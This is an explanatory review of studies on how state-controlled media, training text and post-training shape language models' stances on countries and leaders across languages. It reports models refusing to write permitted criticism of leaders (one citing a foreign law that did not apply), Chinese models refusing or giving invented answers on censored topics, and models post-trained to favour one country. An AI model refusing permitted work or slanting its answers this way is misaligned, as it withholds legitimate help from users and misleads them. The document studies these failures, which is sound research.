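A side study on vaccines supports the idea that a country has more influence over a model's answers in a language it doesn't share with other countries. Waight and colleagues asked models, in the main languages of 59 countries, at what age a child should get a particular vaccine dose. Every model most often gave the age on the American schedule, whatever the language. Where a country's schedule differed from the American one, GPT-4o gave the local age an estimated 8% of the time if 60% of the language's speakers lived there, and just under 17% if 98% did. This is fairly good evidence because national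 pride can hardly affect the age at which a baby should get a vaccine.

The main comparison used 4,941 questions, or about 134 for each country, on the country itself, its institutions and its leaders. Four models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Claude Opus and Claude Sonnet) answered each question in English and in the country's language, and a model judge chose the answer more favourable to the country. The researchers then grouped the countries by their average score on the World Press Freedom Index for 2022 and 2023:

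| Group | Index score | Countries |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 85 or more | Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Lithuania, Norway, Sweden |
| Satisfactory | 70 to 85 | Czechia, Iceland, Italy, Latvia, South Africa |
| Problematic | 55 to 70 | Armenia, Brazil, Bulgaria, Georgia, Greece, Haiti, Hungary, Israel, Japan, Malta, Nepal, Poland, Romania, Serbia, Slovenia, Ukraine |
| Difficult | 40 to 55 | Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Thailand, Uzbekistan |
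| Very serious | Below 40 | India, Pakistan, Tajikistan, Türkiye, Turkmenistan, Vietnam |

In all four models, the less free a country's press was, the more often the judge preferred the answer in that country's language. For the countries with the freest press, the judge preferred the two Claude models' local-language answers close to 50% of the time, so the language made little difference. For the GPT models the rate was somewhat below 50%, so answers in languages such as Finnish or Danish tended to be a little harsher on the country than answers in English.

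The number of countries matters more than the number of questions when comparing press-freedom groups. Asking a model 134 questions about Finland gives a precise result for Finland, but Finland is only one country. The researchers accounted for this by clustering standard errors by country, and the differences between the groups remained.

The six countries in the top group are all Nordic or Baltic, and four of the six in the bottom group are in South or Central Asia. The top group is also much richer. None of the published checks controls for wealth or region, so something else these countries share could account for part of the pattern.

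The choice of index matters less. Waight and colleagues repeated the analysis with five measures from V-Dem, a research project that rates countries' political systems, and got similar results. The relation was weakest for the measure of a government's technical capacity to censor the internet. That makes sense, because a country such as Haiti can have a restricted press without the technology to block websites.

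All four models were obsolete by the time the paper appeared in May 2026. In *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, an article on the political science website Good Authority, the researchers report that they repeated the comparison for 38 countries with GPT-5.5, then OpenAI's latest model, and found the same pattern. They say the findings also held for newer Claude, DeepSeek and Grok models. The result is therefore unlikely to be specific to models from 2023 and 2024. But the same team did the reruns with the same design, so any flaw in the design would affect both sets of results.

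### Other explanations for the pattern

People may write warmly about their own country without pressure from a censor. But Vietnamese makes answers about Vietnam more favorable by a larger amount than Finnish does for Finland, so national pride could explain the pattern only if it were stronger in countries with a less free press. That is possible, but none of the checks measures it.

The questions about leaders could help to distinguish the effect of state control of the press from that of national pride. For most countries, half concern politicians in power and half concern the opposition. Pride in the country should raise the ratings of both groups or neither, while state control of the press should help only those in power. Waight and colleagues report the two groups together and find a much weaker relation with press freedom for leaders than for countries or institutions, especially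 in the Claude models. They think this reflects Claude's tendency to avoid judging political figures. Another possible reason is that higher ratings for the government and lower ratings for the opposition cancelled out.

Politeness is an easier explanation to test. Some languages might make a model more polite about everybody, as Mandarin seems to do in the ratings of world leaders. The researchers therefore asked about the United States and China in each of the 37 languages. If politeness explained the results, the languages of less free countries would also produce warmer answers about the United States, but they generally didn't. This check rules out general politeness but not a habit of deference towards one's own rulers. That habit would be hard to separate from state control, since people may be deferential because criticism is dangerous.

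The check did find one exception, as models gave somewhat more favourable answers about China in the languages of less free countries. Friendly coverage of China in those countries might explain this, but so might a shortage of training text in some languages. A model that has learned little in Turkmen may give bland answers, which are more favourable to Turkmenistan or China than typical English answers and less favourable to Sweden. Blandness could therefore raise the scores of countries with a poor reputation in English and lower those of countries with a good one, which is roughly the pattern the researchers found.

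The translation test removed the languages that GPT-4o handles worst, but it doesn't rule out thin training data as the explanation. A model can translate a question about Tajikistan's courts correctly and still have learned almost nothing about them in Tajik. The better argument against thin data is that the amount of text in a language doesn't closely follow press freedom. Türkiye is in the bottom group although Turkish text is plentiful online, while Iceland and Estonia have a much freer press and languages with few speakers. The gap also widens in larger models, at least for Chinese, which counts against the explanation too. Thin data may exaggerate the results for Turkmenistan and Tajikistan, but it probably doesn't explain the whole pattern. Rerunning the comparison without the smallest languages would be a simple test.

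Waight and colleagues suggest that competition between newspapers explains why answers about governments in countries with the freest press are harsher in the local language than in English. Bad news sells, so Swedish newspapers may be tougher on Swedish governments than foreigners writing in English are. This would still be an effect of the media system, but part of the difference between Sweden and Turkmenistan would come from criticism in Sweden rather than praise in Turkmenistan. That seems to be true of the GPT models. In the Claude models, answers in the languages of the freest countries were as favorable as answers in English, so the difference must come mainly from favorable answers in the languages of the least free countries.

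"Level with English" isn't the same as neutral, because writers in English may admire Sweden and dislike Turkmenistan, which would push the scores in the same direction as state control. To test this, the researchers replaced English with Spanish and then with Chinese for 30% of the questions. The pattern held in every case except Claude Sonnet with Chinese. The attitudes of writers in English therefore can't explain it alone, although Spanish-speaking journalists may well share some of them.

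Finally, a biased judge could explain the results. GPT-4o judged the GPT models' answers and Claude Opus judged the Claude models' answers, but the results were very similar when GPT-4o judged Claude's answers too. For the Claude models, the effect was weaker when the judge read the answers in the country's own language instead of in English. A judge that reads Turkmen badly would choose more or less at random, which would hide a real difference rather than create a false one.

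These checks can't detect a bias that both judges share, and both are American models. The human labels that the team used to correct the judge came only from the China study, so there are none for the other 37 languages.

For China, researchers can rule out other explanations and also train a model on state-scripted news to see whether its answers change, as Waight and colleagues did in an earlier experiment. Nobody has reported doing this for Turkmen, Vietnamese or Turkish, so the claim that state media caused the difference in those languages still depends on an analogy with China.

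### Refusing to criticise a leader

In July 2026, Euronews' *AI chatbots more likely to criticise Western leaders than authoritarian ones* (2026) reported a finding that seems to contradict the English results above, in which models rated democratic leaders more highly. The article covered *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), a study by the Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions. The Board asked ten commercial models to write protest flyers and poems criticising governments and leaders around the world. The models refused 14% of the requests about countries that permit such criticism and 34% of those about countries that restrict it.

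PBS's *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech* (2026) reports that Claude, when asked by the Oversight Board, wrote pamphlets against Donald Trump and King Charles III but declined to write them against the king of Thailand, the Saudi crown prince and China's leader. Gemini 3 Pro refused to write a flyer about the Thai king, citing Thailand's law against insulting the monarchy, although the Board had sent its requests from Australia, where that law doesn't apply.

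The headline is right about what the models were willing to write, but this is weak evidence of which leaders they favour, since a model can decline to write a flyer without approving of its target. When the models did give opinions, they were more likely to recommend supporting governments that permit criticism. They were also more likely to advise against protesting in restrictive countries, but often because protest there is dangerous or illegal rather than out of praise for the government.

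The Board's results therefore fit those of Waight and colleagues only loosely. In both studies, restrictions on speech in a country go together with less criticism of its government. But the Board compared countries rather than query languages, and it measured refusals rather than the tone of answers. If a model had simply learned from a censored press, we would expect it to write flattering answers, especially in the local language. A refusal that mentions the user's safety or a local law looks more like the result of post-training. The Board says it can't determine the cause, and it warns that the reasons a model gives for refusing are not reliable evidence of why it refused.

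## How does training text become a stance?

Pretraining alone can lead a model to praise a government in one language and criticise it in another, because a model that predicts text well has to imitate the people who usually write in each language. But the model uses the same parameters for every language, so what it learns from English text can also affect its answers in Chinese. The gap between its Chinese and English answers depends on how much of what it learns is shared between the two languages.

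### Why a model imitates a language's writers

Suppose that 80 of every 100 reports in A's language continue "air defences shot down an" with "intruder", and the other 20 continue it with "unarmed plane". Pretraining penalises each prediction by −ln(*q*), where *q* is the probability that the model gave to the wording that actually followed. If the model gives "intruder" a probability of *p* and "unarmed plane" the rest, then

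average penalty = −0.8 × ln(*p*) − 0.2 × ln(1 − *p*)

An even-handed model, with *p* = 0.5, has an average penalty of 0.69. The penalty falls to 0.50 at *p* = 0.8 and rises again to 0.64 at *p* = 0.95. Training therefore pushes the model towards the proportions in A's newspapers, because a model more even-handed or more partisan than those newspapers would predict their text worse.

The proportions may be reversed in B's language. The model can match both sets of newspapers because the preceding words show which language to continue in. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* hypothesizes that a prompt in a given language probably makes the model rely more on the evidence and framings common in that language's part of the corpus. Official phrases in a question can have the same effect, and may have had it in some of the WildChat requests.

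News reports rarely answer the questions users ask chatbots, such as whether A was justified. Models probably turn wording into a stance by learning which words appear together. If "intruder" usually appears near "violated" and "ignored warnings", a model that has learned this will give "A acted in self-defence" a higher probability, even if no article contains that sentence. This account is an inference, but researchers can test it by adding news to a model's training and then asking it political questions.

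### What the languages share

A model passes text through a stack of layers, each of which transforms the numbers that represent the text. *When Meanings Meet* (2026) summarises a common account in which a multilingual model's early layers turn the input into concepts shared across languages, its middle layers work on those concepts, and its last layers turn the result into the output language. The evidence for this account includes experiments by Dumas and colleagues, who copied a model's internal activity from one prompt into another and showed that some concepts don't depend on the language.

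*The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* (2025) reports a similar pattern in Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, for 1,000 sentences in each of five languages. The sentences were grouped by language in the first layers, moved together in the middle layers and separated again in the last layers. The shared space in the middle layers was close to English, and the Japanese and Korean sentences never fully joined it.

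If models convert everything into English internally, associations from English text could influence their answers in every language. Whether models do this is less clear than it once seemed. Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026), in *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, compared several ways of identifying the language of the same internal states. When they converted an intermediate layer directly into words, they often got English, but English was less prominent when they compared the layer's numbers with the patterns typical of each language. When Llama 2 translated between two languages other than English, English words kept a fairly high probability during its internal processing. This tendency was weaker in Aya 23 and weaker still in Apertus, which are both more multilingual.

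English seems to be the default output language of some models. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) describes experiments that changed a model's output language by altering its internal state. Pushing the model towards English was much easier than pushing it away from English, and removing the component for Chinese or Spanish made it revert to English. A Spanish refusal remained a refusal when pushed towards English, so the decision to refuse was at least partly independent of the language.

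However, a model may use the same concept in two languages and still express different judgements about it. For example, it could represent Crimea the same way in Russian and Ukrainian, but be more likely to use "rejoined" when answering in Russian and "annexed" when answering in Ukrainian.

### Facts that stay in one language

Models share individual facts between languages much less than this picture of common concepts suggests. Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, invented 2,048 facts, such as that a company called Cultramive sells silver-plated bicycles. They pretrained small bilingual models from scratch and inserted texts about each fact between 0 and 1,000 times in each language. Then they tested the models with multiple-choice questions and calculated

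sharing score = 100 × (accuracy gained per mention in the other language) ÷ (accuracy gained per mention in the question's language)

A score of 100% means that a mention in either language is equally useful. An English–Arabic model with 360 million parameters scored 0.9%, so roughly 110 mentions in one language helped as much as one mention in the other. An English–Russian model scored 1.9%. Increasing the size to 7 billion parameters raised the score to only 5.9%.

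This separation can occur without any difference in grammar or culture. Gaber and colleagues trained a model on two copies of English that were identical except for the ID numbers assigned to their tokens. The model's score for sharing between the copies was −2.6%, which is effectively zero given the noise. When the researchers made matching tokens share half of their internal description, the score rose to 82.7%, but when the tokens shared only a fifth, it was 8.6%. Languages that share written characters, and therefore tokens, should influence each other more than languages that don't.

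In *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026) took a small model trained on English and continued its pretraining on Persian. In one version, they deleted every Persian sentence that mentioned the subjects of 500 chosen facts. On five-choice questions in Persian, the model scored 46.6% after training on the full Persian text and 32.4% after training on the reduced text. It had scored 26.0% before it learned any Persian, so knowledge from English added about six points at most. Deleting a similar amount of text at random did not lower accuracy.

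Deleting only the sentences that named both the subject and the answer left accuracy at 40.0%. Oji and colleagues suspect that the model inferred the facts from the rest of the document. A developer who removed every sentence that described Crimea as "rejoined" might similarly leave most of the Russian account in place.

The model carried over more facts from English to Persian when English texts mentioned the subject more often. Of the facts it got right in English, it also got 41.5% right in Persian when the subject was known worldwide, but 25.0% when the subject belonged to the Persian-speaking world. The typical worldwide subject appeared about 196,000 times in the English text, and the typical Persian one 284 times. A model's answer about a provincial governor probably depends mainly on local-language text, while heavy coverage of an event in English newspapers, such as the invasion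 of Ukraine, is more likely to influence answers in every language.

These experiments used models far smaller than commercial ones, and Gaber and colleagues kept translations of the same document out of their corpora. Real corpora contain many translations, which may help models connect languages. A general judgement, such as that invading a neighbour is wrong, may also transfer between languages more easily than the product line of an invented company.

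What the languages share also depends on which languages are in the training text. *Double Trouble* (Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos, 2026) trained 40 small models that differed mainly in whether they learned only English or English plus one of eight other languages. It then measured where 1,000 English concepts lay on 50 scales, such as how close "wedding dress" was to "red" and to "white". Even when the amount of English was the same, adding a language moved the English concepts more than changing an English-only model's random starting numbers typically did. The same concept could move in opposite directions depending on the added language. The scales measure associations rather than stances, but the result suggests that Chinese text can slightly change how a model answers in English.

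### A toy model

A simple formula shows how the separate and shared parts combine. It is an invented illustration, and its numbers are not estimates for any real model:

stance in a language = *w* × (average of that language's text) + (1 − *w*) × (average of the shared pool)

Stances run from −1 (hostile to China's government) to +1 (favourable). The weight *w* is the share of the answer that comes from text in the query language. The rest comes from the shared pool, which is what the model has learned from all languages together. Suppose Chinese text averages +0.6, English text −0.3 and the pool −0.2. With *w* = 0.5, the Chinese answer is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × (−0.2) = +0.2, and the English answer is 0.5 × (−0.3) + 0.5 × (−0.2) = −0.25.

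| *w* | Answer in Chinese | Answer in English | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.20 | −0.20 | 0 |
| 0.5 | +0.20 | −0.25 | 0.45 |
| 1 | +0.60 | −0.30 | 0.90 |

The gap equals *w* multiplied by the difference between the two languages' averages. The pool cancels out, so comparing query languages doesn't reveal the pool's slant. At *w* = 0 the model takes the same stance in both languages, but that stance still leans against China's government. Waight and colleagues similarly write that a company could remove the gap in a commercial model by translating every question internally, but that this would hide a symptom of institutional influence without removing the influence.

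The formula also shows why new text should most affect answers in its own language. Suppose the pool contains only English and Chinese text, so that an average of −0.2 means eight ninths of it is English. If additional state media raises the Chinese average from +0.6 to +0.8, the pool's average rises to about −0.18. With *w* = 0.5, the Chinese answer rises by 0.11 and the English answer by 0.01.

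A single value of *w* is too simple, though. The results on Persian suggest that *w* is higher for local subjects than for world-famous ones, and the experiments with copied English suggest that some pairs of languages share more than others. The formula also ignores post-training and the wording of the question.

Waight and colleagues expect an institution to have the most influence when it produces a large amount of one kind of content, repeats its key phrases consistently, and writes in a language that is rare in the corpus and mostly confined to its own country. In the toy model, an institution can easily move a rare language's average because there is little other text. But a model that has learned little from a language may rely more on the pool, which would lower *w*. The formula doesn't show which effect is stronger for a language such as Turkmen.

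### Training a model on scripted news

In their third study, Waight and colleagues tested directly whether state media changes a model's stance. Ideally they would have trained many large models from scratch on different mixtures, but the cost was prohibitive. They used continued pretraining on Llama 2 13B instead, an open model whose original corpus contained very little Chinese and therefore hardly any Chinese state media. Separate copies of the model learned from three kinds of Chinese text:

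- scripted news, taken from the government-scripted newspaper articles used in the first study
- other state-controlled news without a known script, matched to the scripted articles by broad topic, year and length
- ordinary web pages from CulturaX, matched by length, with no more than slight overlap with state-coordinated text

Each copy went through 64,000 training examples of up to 512 tokens, and the researchers saved a version after every 6,400. They then briefly post-trained every saved version, and an otherwise unchanged Llama 2 for comparison, on the same 6,706 instructions and answers, mostly in English. GPT-4o judged pairs of answers to 144 questions about China's leaders, institutions and political system, choosing the more favourable answer in each pair. If the extra Chinese text had no effect, each saved version's answers should have been chosen about half the time.

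After training on only 6,400 examples of scripted news, the model gave the more favourable answer in almost 80% of comparisons on questions in Chinese. All three kinds of text made its answers more favourable, but scripted news had the largest effect. Chinese text in general therefore accounts for part of the change, and scripted news has a further effect that other state-controlled news on similar topics doesn't have. Answers about other countries changed much less.

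The change could be large enough to reverse an answer. When the researchers asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the comparison model answered yes, as did the version trained on ordinary web pages. Both versions trained on news answered no. The one trained on unscripted state news described a hybrid system, and the one trained on scripted news answered that China's socialist system "fully reflects people's democracy".

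But not every favourable answer came from propaganda. When asked whether local elections in China are fair, the version trained on ordinary web pages answered yes and added that China has a multi-party system in which voters choose freely. This looks at least partly like a small model's factual error. A judge asked only which answer is more favourable can't distinguish such errors from a learned political stance.

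### Spillover into other languages

Training on scripted Chinese news also changed answers in other languages. The effect was largest in traditional Chinese, then Japanese, then Korean, which share progressively fewer tokens with the simplified Chinese of the training articles. Answers in English became more favourable, but by less than answers in Chinese.

This order fits Gaber and colleagues' finding that shared tokens help knowledge cross between languages. Political similarity explains the order less well, since Vietnam has a ruling communist party, yet scripted news affected Vietnamese answers less than Japanese ones. Vietnamese has borrowed many Chinese words, but it uses the Latin alphabet. The toy model can't reproduce the difference between Vietnamese and Japanese answers because all its languages draw on one pool. A better version would let Chinese text contribute more to Japanese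 answers than to Spanish ones.

Waight and colleagues repeated the experiment on Llama 3.1 8B, a newer but smaller model, and reached the same conclusions about scripted news and spillover. The results also held when they trained fewer of the model's parameters and when the judge rated each answer separately instead of comparing it with another.

In one variation, the researchers translated the post-training instructions into Chinese, and the extra pretraining then made less difference to answers in Chinese. Post-training in the query language may partly overwrite what the model learned from the news. Alternatively, the text a model sees last may simply influence it more, and this model finished its training on ordinary Chinese text.

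### How far this resembles training from scratch

The timing of the scripted news is the main reason for caution. Later examples tend to influence a model more than earlier ones, and the scripted news came after almost all the other training text. Ordinary pretraining mixes documents from different sources together. The first 6,400 examples contained at most 3.3 million tokens, compared with about 2 trillion in Llama 2's original pretraining, and they would probably have had far less effect if scattered through that original corpus.

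Llama 2 had also been trained on so little Chinese that the new scripted articles largely determined the average content of its Chinese training text. In CulturaX, by contrast, documents that match state-coordinated text make up less than 2% of the Chinese pages, though a far larger share of the pages about politics. A commercial model has therefore also been trained on millions of other Chinese pages, some critical of the government.

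The match between scripted and unscripted news is also imperfect. The researchers could match articles only on broad categories, such as local politics or business and finance, and they dropped the 12.7% of scripted articles for which they found no match. Some of the extra effect of scripted news could therefore come from its subjects rather than its wording.

Waight and colleagues accept that they can't tell how closely their experiment resembles commercial training, and present it as evidence of a plausible mechanism. It is strong evidence that the mechanism is plausible, because they controlled what the model learned from and the text written most directly by the state had the largest effect. It is much weaker evidence about how large the effect is in a commercial chatbot.

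A more realistic test would train otherwise identical models from scratch, with and without one country's state media. *MAPLE* (2026) shows that something close to this is feasible at a small scale. It trained 33 models from scratch, some on news from one continent and others on news from several. The training data for eight of them left out a continent. It tested how well the models answer questions about different places, but not which side they take.

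### An earlier experiment with partisan news

Before the Nature study, Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) trained models on slanted news and measured their politics. Their paper, *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, studied left and right in English-language politics. They collected six corpora of similar size, from left-wing, centrist and right-wing news sites and from left-wing, right-wing and non-political Reddit forums. They then continued pretraining two early models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, on each corpus and gave the resulting models the Political Compass Test.

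Feng and colleagues found that left-wing text generally moved the models to the left and right-wing text to the right. The largest shift they highlight came from left-wing Reddit text, which moved RoBERTa from 2.97 to −3.03 on a social scale that runs from −10 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative). Most shifts were small. On average, Reddit text moved RoBERTa by 1.60 points on this scale, and news text moved it by only 0.64. They concluded that a leaning acquired in pretraining is hard to change.

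These results can be consistent with the near-80% win rate for scripted news, because a win rate doesn't measure how far the answers moved. RoBERTa and GPT-2 had also already learned from a great deal of English text, which the new English articles had to outweigh, while Llama 2 had seen almost no Chinese. Because answers to the Political Compass Test are so unstable, the direction of Feng and colleagues' results is more trustworthy than their exact size.

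### Do models share the stances of their corpora?

Experiments with continued pretraining show what added text can do, but not whether ordinary models resemble the corpora they learned from. Ceron and colleagues compared the stances of three families of open models, OLMo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia, with those in samples of their training data. They covered eight policy issues, including migration, the welfare state and the environment. For the data, a language model labelled documents as supporting or opposing a policy, and the score was

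stance of the data = (supporting documents − opposing documents) ÷ (supporting documents + opposing documents)

A corpus with 300 documents in favour of a policy and 100 against would score 0.5. The researchers measured the models' stances by their agreement with 239 statements from European voting-advice websites, which help voters compare their views with those of the parties.

The correlation between model and data was strong, averaging 0.88 across seven pairs of a model and a dataset. It ranged from 0.66 for Pythia to 0.96 for a version of OLMo 3 and its post-training dialogues. Pythia's correlation was not statistically significant, partly because the model gave many unusable answers. Five of the seven pairs involve OLMo 3 at different stages of training, so the pairs are not seven independent tests.

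Each correlation is also based on only eight points, one for each issue, so a single unusual issue could change it considerably. For Falcon 2, the correlation was 0.88, with an uncertainty range of 0.46 to 0.98.

A bigger problem is that the corpora resemble each other. The stances in the four pretraining datasets had an average correlation of 0.96, even though the researchers had chosen models whose training data did not overlap. OLMo 3 would therefore probably match Falcon 2's corpus almost as well as its own. The result is consistent with models absorbing the stances of their training text, but it can't show that changing the text would change the model's stances. Ceron and colleagues describe it as an association rather than proof of cause.

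Only one of the eight issues, "open foreign policy", concerns foreign affairs. It was also among the harder issues to label, and two human annotators agreed only moderately on it. All the datasets favored an open foreign policy, but Pythia's answers showed no clear stance. A general attitude to foreign policy is weak evidence of whether a model will blame A or B for shooting down an aircraft. Because both the documents and the questions were in English, the study can't estimate *w* or show whether Chinese answers resemble Chinese text more than English text.

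*One Model, Many Morals* (2025) traced a model's answers to moral questions in several languages back to training documents with similar wording. For English answers, 96.4% of those documents came from pretraining. Pretraining was also the largest source for Arabic, Chinese, Hindi and Spanish, but for Russian a much larger share came from later training stages. One suggested reason is that pretraining contains plenty of English, while useful examples in some other languages are more concentrated in the later data. Similar wording doesn't prove that a document caused an answer, but the most influential text in a language may not always be the news and web pages used in pretraining.

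## How much of the slant comes from post-training?

Post-training can make a model favour one country, and it probably causes most refusals to discuss politics. Researchers disagree about whether it is also the main source of national slant. Bladon and Bent argue in *It's the Humans, Not the Data* that the slant comes from post-training, not pretraining. Their results support the narrower conclusion that at least one Chinese model showed a strong preference for China only after post-training.

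### Seven models before and after post-training

Bladon and Bent tested the base and post-trained versions of seven open models. The three Western models are Mistral 7B from France, and Meta's Llama 3 and Google's Gemma 4 from the United States. The four Chinese models are Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, Baichuan 2, Zhipu's GLM 4 and 01.AI's Yi 1.5. The researchers ran their forced-choice scenarios in English, French and Chinese, using all 28 possible pairs of eight countries.

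If pretraining were the only source of slant, a model's score should stay about the same after post-training. The table gives the Chinese models' log-odds of choosing China over the other country when prompted in English, along with the equivalent probabilities.

| Model | Base | Post-trained | Chance of choosing China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | −0.15 | +2.91 | 46% → 95% |
| Baichuan 2 | −0.25 | +0.17 | 44% → 54% |
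| GLM 4 | −1.47 | −0.10 | 19% → 48% |
| Yi 1.5 | −0.47 | −0.72 | 38% → 33% |

All three Western models moved against China, by between 0.72 and 2.04. Mistral ended furthest from China, at −2.77, or a 6% chance.

Six of the seven base models scored between −0.73 and −0.15. Bladon and Bent call these scores near-neutral, but that fits Qwen's −0.15 better than −0.73, which means only a one-in-three chance for China. GLM's base model scored −1.47. Bladon and Bent report it separately because they suspect the published "base" version had already been trained on instruction-style data.

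Qwen's change is unlikely to be a quirk of the test. Its preference for China persisted under three other wordings of the question. Telling it to answer as neutrally as possible cut the score from 3.09 to 1.37 but didn't remove the preference. In scenarios with invented countries, Qwen most favoured the Chinese-sounding Zhaodong and least favoured the English-sounding Bretherland, so it wasn't only repeating what it had learned about real foreign policy. Its preference for China also varied with the opposing country, from about +1 against Indonesia and Venezuela to above +4 against Japan, the United States and France.

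Mistral's post-trained version scored −1.46 for France in English and +0.45 in French, the largest difference between the two languages among the seven models. Gemma and Llama also moved from slightly against France in English to slightly in favour of it in French, and Gemma's score in French (+0.57) was higher than Mistral's. Mistral is the only French model in the sample, so its result can't show whether a developer's home language usually has this effect.

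### Limits of the before-and-after comparison

Post-training moved six of the seven models towards what Bladon and Bent count as their developer's side. If each model were equally likely to move either way, the probability of a split at least this lopsided would be

*p* = 2 × (7 + 1) ÷ 2⁷ = 0.125

because 8 of the 128 possible outcomes have six or seven models moving towards their developer's side, and another 8 have six or seven moving away. One time in eight is too often to rule out chance. A test that also uses the size of each change gives *p* = 0.032, but Qwen and Mistral account for most of the total change. Without GLM, whose base model is doubtful, the count falls to five of six, and *p* rises to 0.22.

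The count also defines a developer's "side" loosely, because it uses only scores for China. Mistral counts as moving towards its home side because it moved against China, although in English its post-trained version chose France less than a fifth of the time. For Western labs, the result therefore measures attitudes to China and provides little evidence about loyalty to France or the United States.

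Only Qwen clearly favoured China after post-training, and even that result weakened when Bladon and Bent asked each post-trained model to explain its reasoning in a sentence or two before choosing. Qwen's score fell from +2.91 to +0.84, or a 70% chance of choosing China. Its actual choices split almost evenly, because it tended to pick whichever country was named second. GLM, which had seemed neutral, now scored −2.47. A user who reads such answers would get a different impression of both models than the table gives.

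Five of the seven post-trained models became more favourable to China when prompted in Chinese, which could easily be chance (*p* = 0.45). Chinese prompts also did not affect the post-trained models significantly more than they affected the base models (*p* = 0.66).

The base models' results may be more informative. All seven became more favourable to China in Chinese, by 0.06 to 0.81. The same sign test would give *p* = 0.016. The changes are small, the two largest come from the doubtful Mistral and GLM bases, and the Chinese scenarios imitate the style of a state news agency. Still, the results suggest that some of the difference between languages exists before post-training, which fits poorly with the paper's title.

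Forced-choice tests may also miss what a base model has learned. A base model answers a multiple-choice question by predicting which letter the test's author would mark as correct, and a scenario that gives each country a plausible case offers few clues. A score near zero may reflect uncertainty about the answer key, even if the model would write one-sided news articles. Bladon and Bent accept this in general, but they think post-training probably created Qwen's preference, because its base model gave almost all its probability to the two answer letters and still showed no preference.

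The seven models have only 7 to 9 billion parameters, so larger ones may behave differently. The scenarios also leave out Taiwan, Xinjiang, Tiananmen and other subjects on which Chinese labs have the most reason to control answers, so the test may understate how much those labs do so. The test also can't show why a preference appeared. Alibaba might have trained Qwen to favour China, or the preference might be a side effect of training it to be helpful or to avoid certain subjects.

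### Political figures in six languages

Open-ended answers give a broader picture of how models from different countries differ. In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of Their Creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024) asked 19 models from the United States, Europe, Israel, Russia, China and the Gulf to describe 3,991 political figures. The models answered in whichever of the six official UN languages they support. In a new conversation, the researchers showed each description to the model that wrote it and asked what the writer probably thought of the person, from "very negative" to "very positive". They averaged the ratings for figures associated with particular political positions, such as support for human rights or for a stronger central government.

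The study has since appeared in the journal *npj Artificial Intelligence*. Dolan (2026) summarises the findings in *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators*. Western models described figures associated with human rights and inclusion more positively. Chinese models were more favourable to figures associated with state stability and economic control, and more critical of people whom China treats as dissidents. Asking the same model in Chinese instead of English also often changed its leaning.

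In the preprint, American models asked in English gave much better ratings to Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists than Chinese models asked in Chinese did. The Chinese models gave better ratings mainly to Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders. The differences between makers' regions broadly resembled those between the regions' languages, so the effects of maker and language added together.

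A lab chooses both its training corpus and its post-training, so a difference between Chinese and American models could come from either. Differences between models from the same country are better evidence. Google's Gemini favoured figures associated with progressive values, while xAI's Grok leaned towards conservative nationalism. Neither company publishes its corpus, but both presumably train on much of the same English-language web, so later training is the more likely source of the difference. Silma, a Saudi model built on Google's Gemma, had ratings among the furthest from those of Western models. The work done after Google's pretraining must explain much of that distance, unless the original Gemma was already unusual.

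Each model rated its own descriptions, so it may have missed its own slant. Buyl and colleagues also compared the models with each other instead of with a neutral standard, so their results show that Chinese and American models differ but not which are further from the facts.

### Refusals and errors in Chinese models

Refusals are the clearest sign of post-training. If censors keep a protest out of the newspapers, a model trained on them may lack information about it or describe it wrongly. But training on newspapers wouldn't cause a model to apologise and say that, as an AI assistant, it can provide only objective information. ChatGLM, a Chinese model, gave this answer to some of the questions in Pan and Xu's *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026).

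Pan and Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese and five American models from 2023 and 2025. Most questions were about events, people and subjects the Chinese government is known to censor. They asked each model each question in up to 100 separate conversations. When asked in Chinese, Baichuan refused to answer 60% of the time, DeepSeek about 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. None of the American models refused more than 2.8% of the time.

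The difference in error rates was smaller. Between 8% and 22% of the Chinese models' answers were completely inaccurate, compared with 6% to 10% for the American models checked. Some errors left out the main point, such as an answer on internet censorship that didn't mention any blocking. Others were inventions, such as one Chinese model's description of Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons technology. This might be a guess by a model that had learned almost nothing about him, so errors are weaker evidence of deliberate training than refusals.

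Pan and Xu tested two other explanations. If gaps in Chinese-language text caused the refusals, each model should refuse far more often in Chinese than in English. The models did refuse more in Chinese, but that difference was much smaller than the one between Chinese and American models. If the Chinese models were less capable, they should also do badly on harmless subjects. But on 30 less sensitive questions, the gap in refusals between Chinese and American models was much smaller.

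This makes government pressure on developers a likely cause. Chinese rules that took effect in August 2023 require generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values". The version of ChatGLM in the study predates the rules and refused least often of the Chinese models. But ChatGLM came out of academic research, which might explain its low refusal rate just as well. Pan and Xu stress that their study is observational and doesn't prove that the rules caused the refusals.

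Not every refusal comes from the model itself. Ernie Bot's service sometimes told users to change the subject and then erased the conversation, which suggests a separate filter. American models also refuse some political requests, as they did in the Oversight Board's tests of protest writing, even though the United States has no such law. Fortune (2026) reports that the Board calls this "censorship-by-proxy".

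Newer Chinese models often turn to material about China instead of refusing to answer. *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026), from the Bratislava institute CEIAS, describes an April 2026 test in which four models were asked the same 40 questions about 37 countries and territories, in English and Mandarin. When asked how Australia views the international order, Kimi K2.5 began with Australia but soon moved on to the leadership of the Chinese Communist Party and a "community with a shared future for mankind". Claude judged the answers and marked those in which material about China substantially displaced the country in the question.

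| Model | English | Mandarin |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 41% | 83% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 35% | 75% |
| GLM-5 | 8% | 62% |
| Qwen 3.5 | about 14% | about 14% |

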